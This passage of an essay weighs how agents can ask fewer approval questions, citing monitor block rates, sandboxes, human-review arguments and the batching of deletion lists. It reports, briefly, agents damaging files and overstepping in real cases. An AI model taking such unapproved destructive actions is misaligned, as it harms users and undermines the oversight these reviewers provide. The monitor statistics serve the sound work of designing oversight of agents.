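People who want agents to ask fewer questions argue that users who get too many prompts turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the command. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. If too many prompts are the reason, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is often no review.

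An automated reviewer can also be much more selective than the detector in the first table. Auto mode's has two stages, a quick filter and then a more careful look at whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. At those rates, this is what would happen with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000:

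| | Dangerous actions blocked | Correct actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 9.3 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 |

The second stage loses one correct catch but avoids about 800 false alarms. Most blocks don't interrupt anyone, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer, which blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7 percent of chats lead to at least one interruption.

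Running an agent in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage a command can do, can also reduce questions without relying on the model's judgment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code produced 84 percent fewer prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox.

Others accept more questions, at least where harm is permanent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people need to supervise agents as they work, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. They agree that constantly giving approval wears people down, but would keep the reviewer and change the working conditions. For example, a company could rotate reviewers and train them to recognize fatigue, and developers could add friction where careful thought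 matters most.

Warnings can be worth having even if people ignore most of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that studies have linked hospital warning systems to reductions in medication errors of up to 81 percent, although doctors' override rates can exceed 90 percent. Under the break-even formula, a low refusal rate is acceptable if the errors are harmful enough.

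Anthropic also takes this side for high-stakes changes to production systems, where it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. It concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about routine actions and about dangers that a model can recognize. For a danger like a legal hold, the agent needs a person's knowledge, and it can get it with far fewer questions by asking about many actions at once. Suppose it submits its 10,000 deletions as 100 lists of 100 files. Together the lists contain all 10 errors, so even if a reviewer spots only 13.6 percent of them, asking is worthwhile as long as an error is more than 74 times as bad as having to check a list. Checking a list takes longer than reading one command, and a reviewer may skim it. But a lawyer who would click through a hundred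 prompts about single files might well stop at a list headed "Cafeteria menus".
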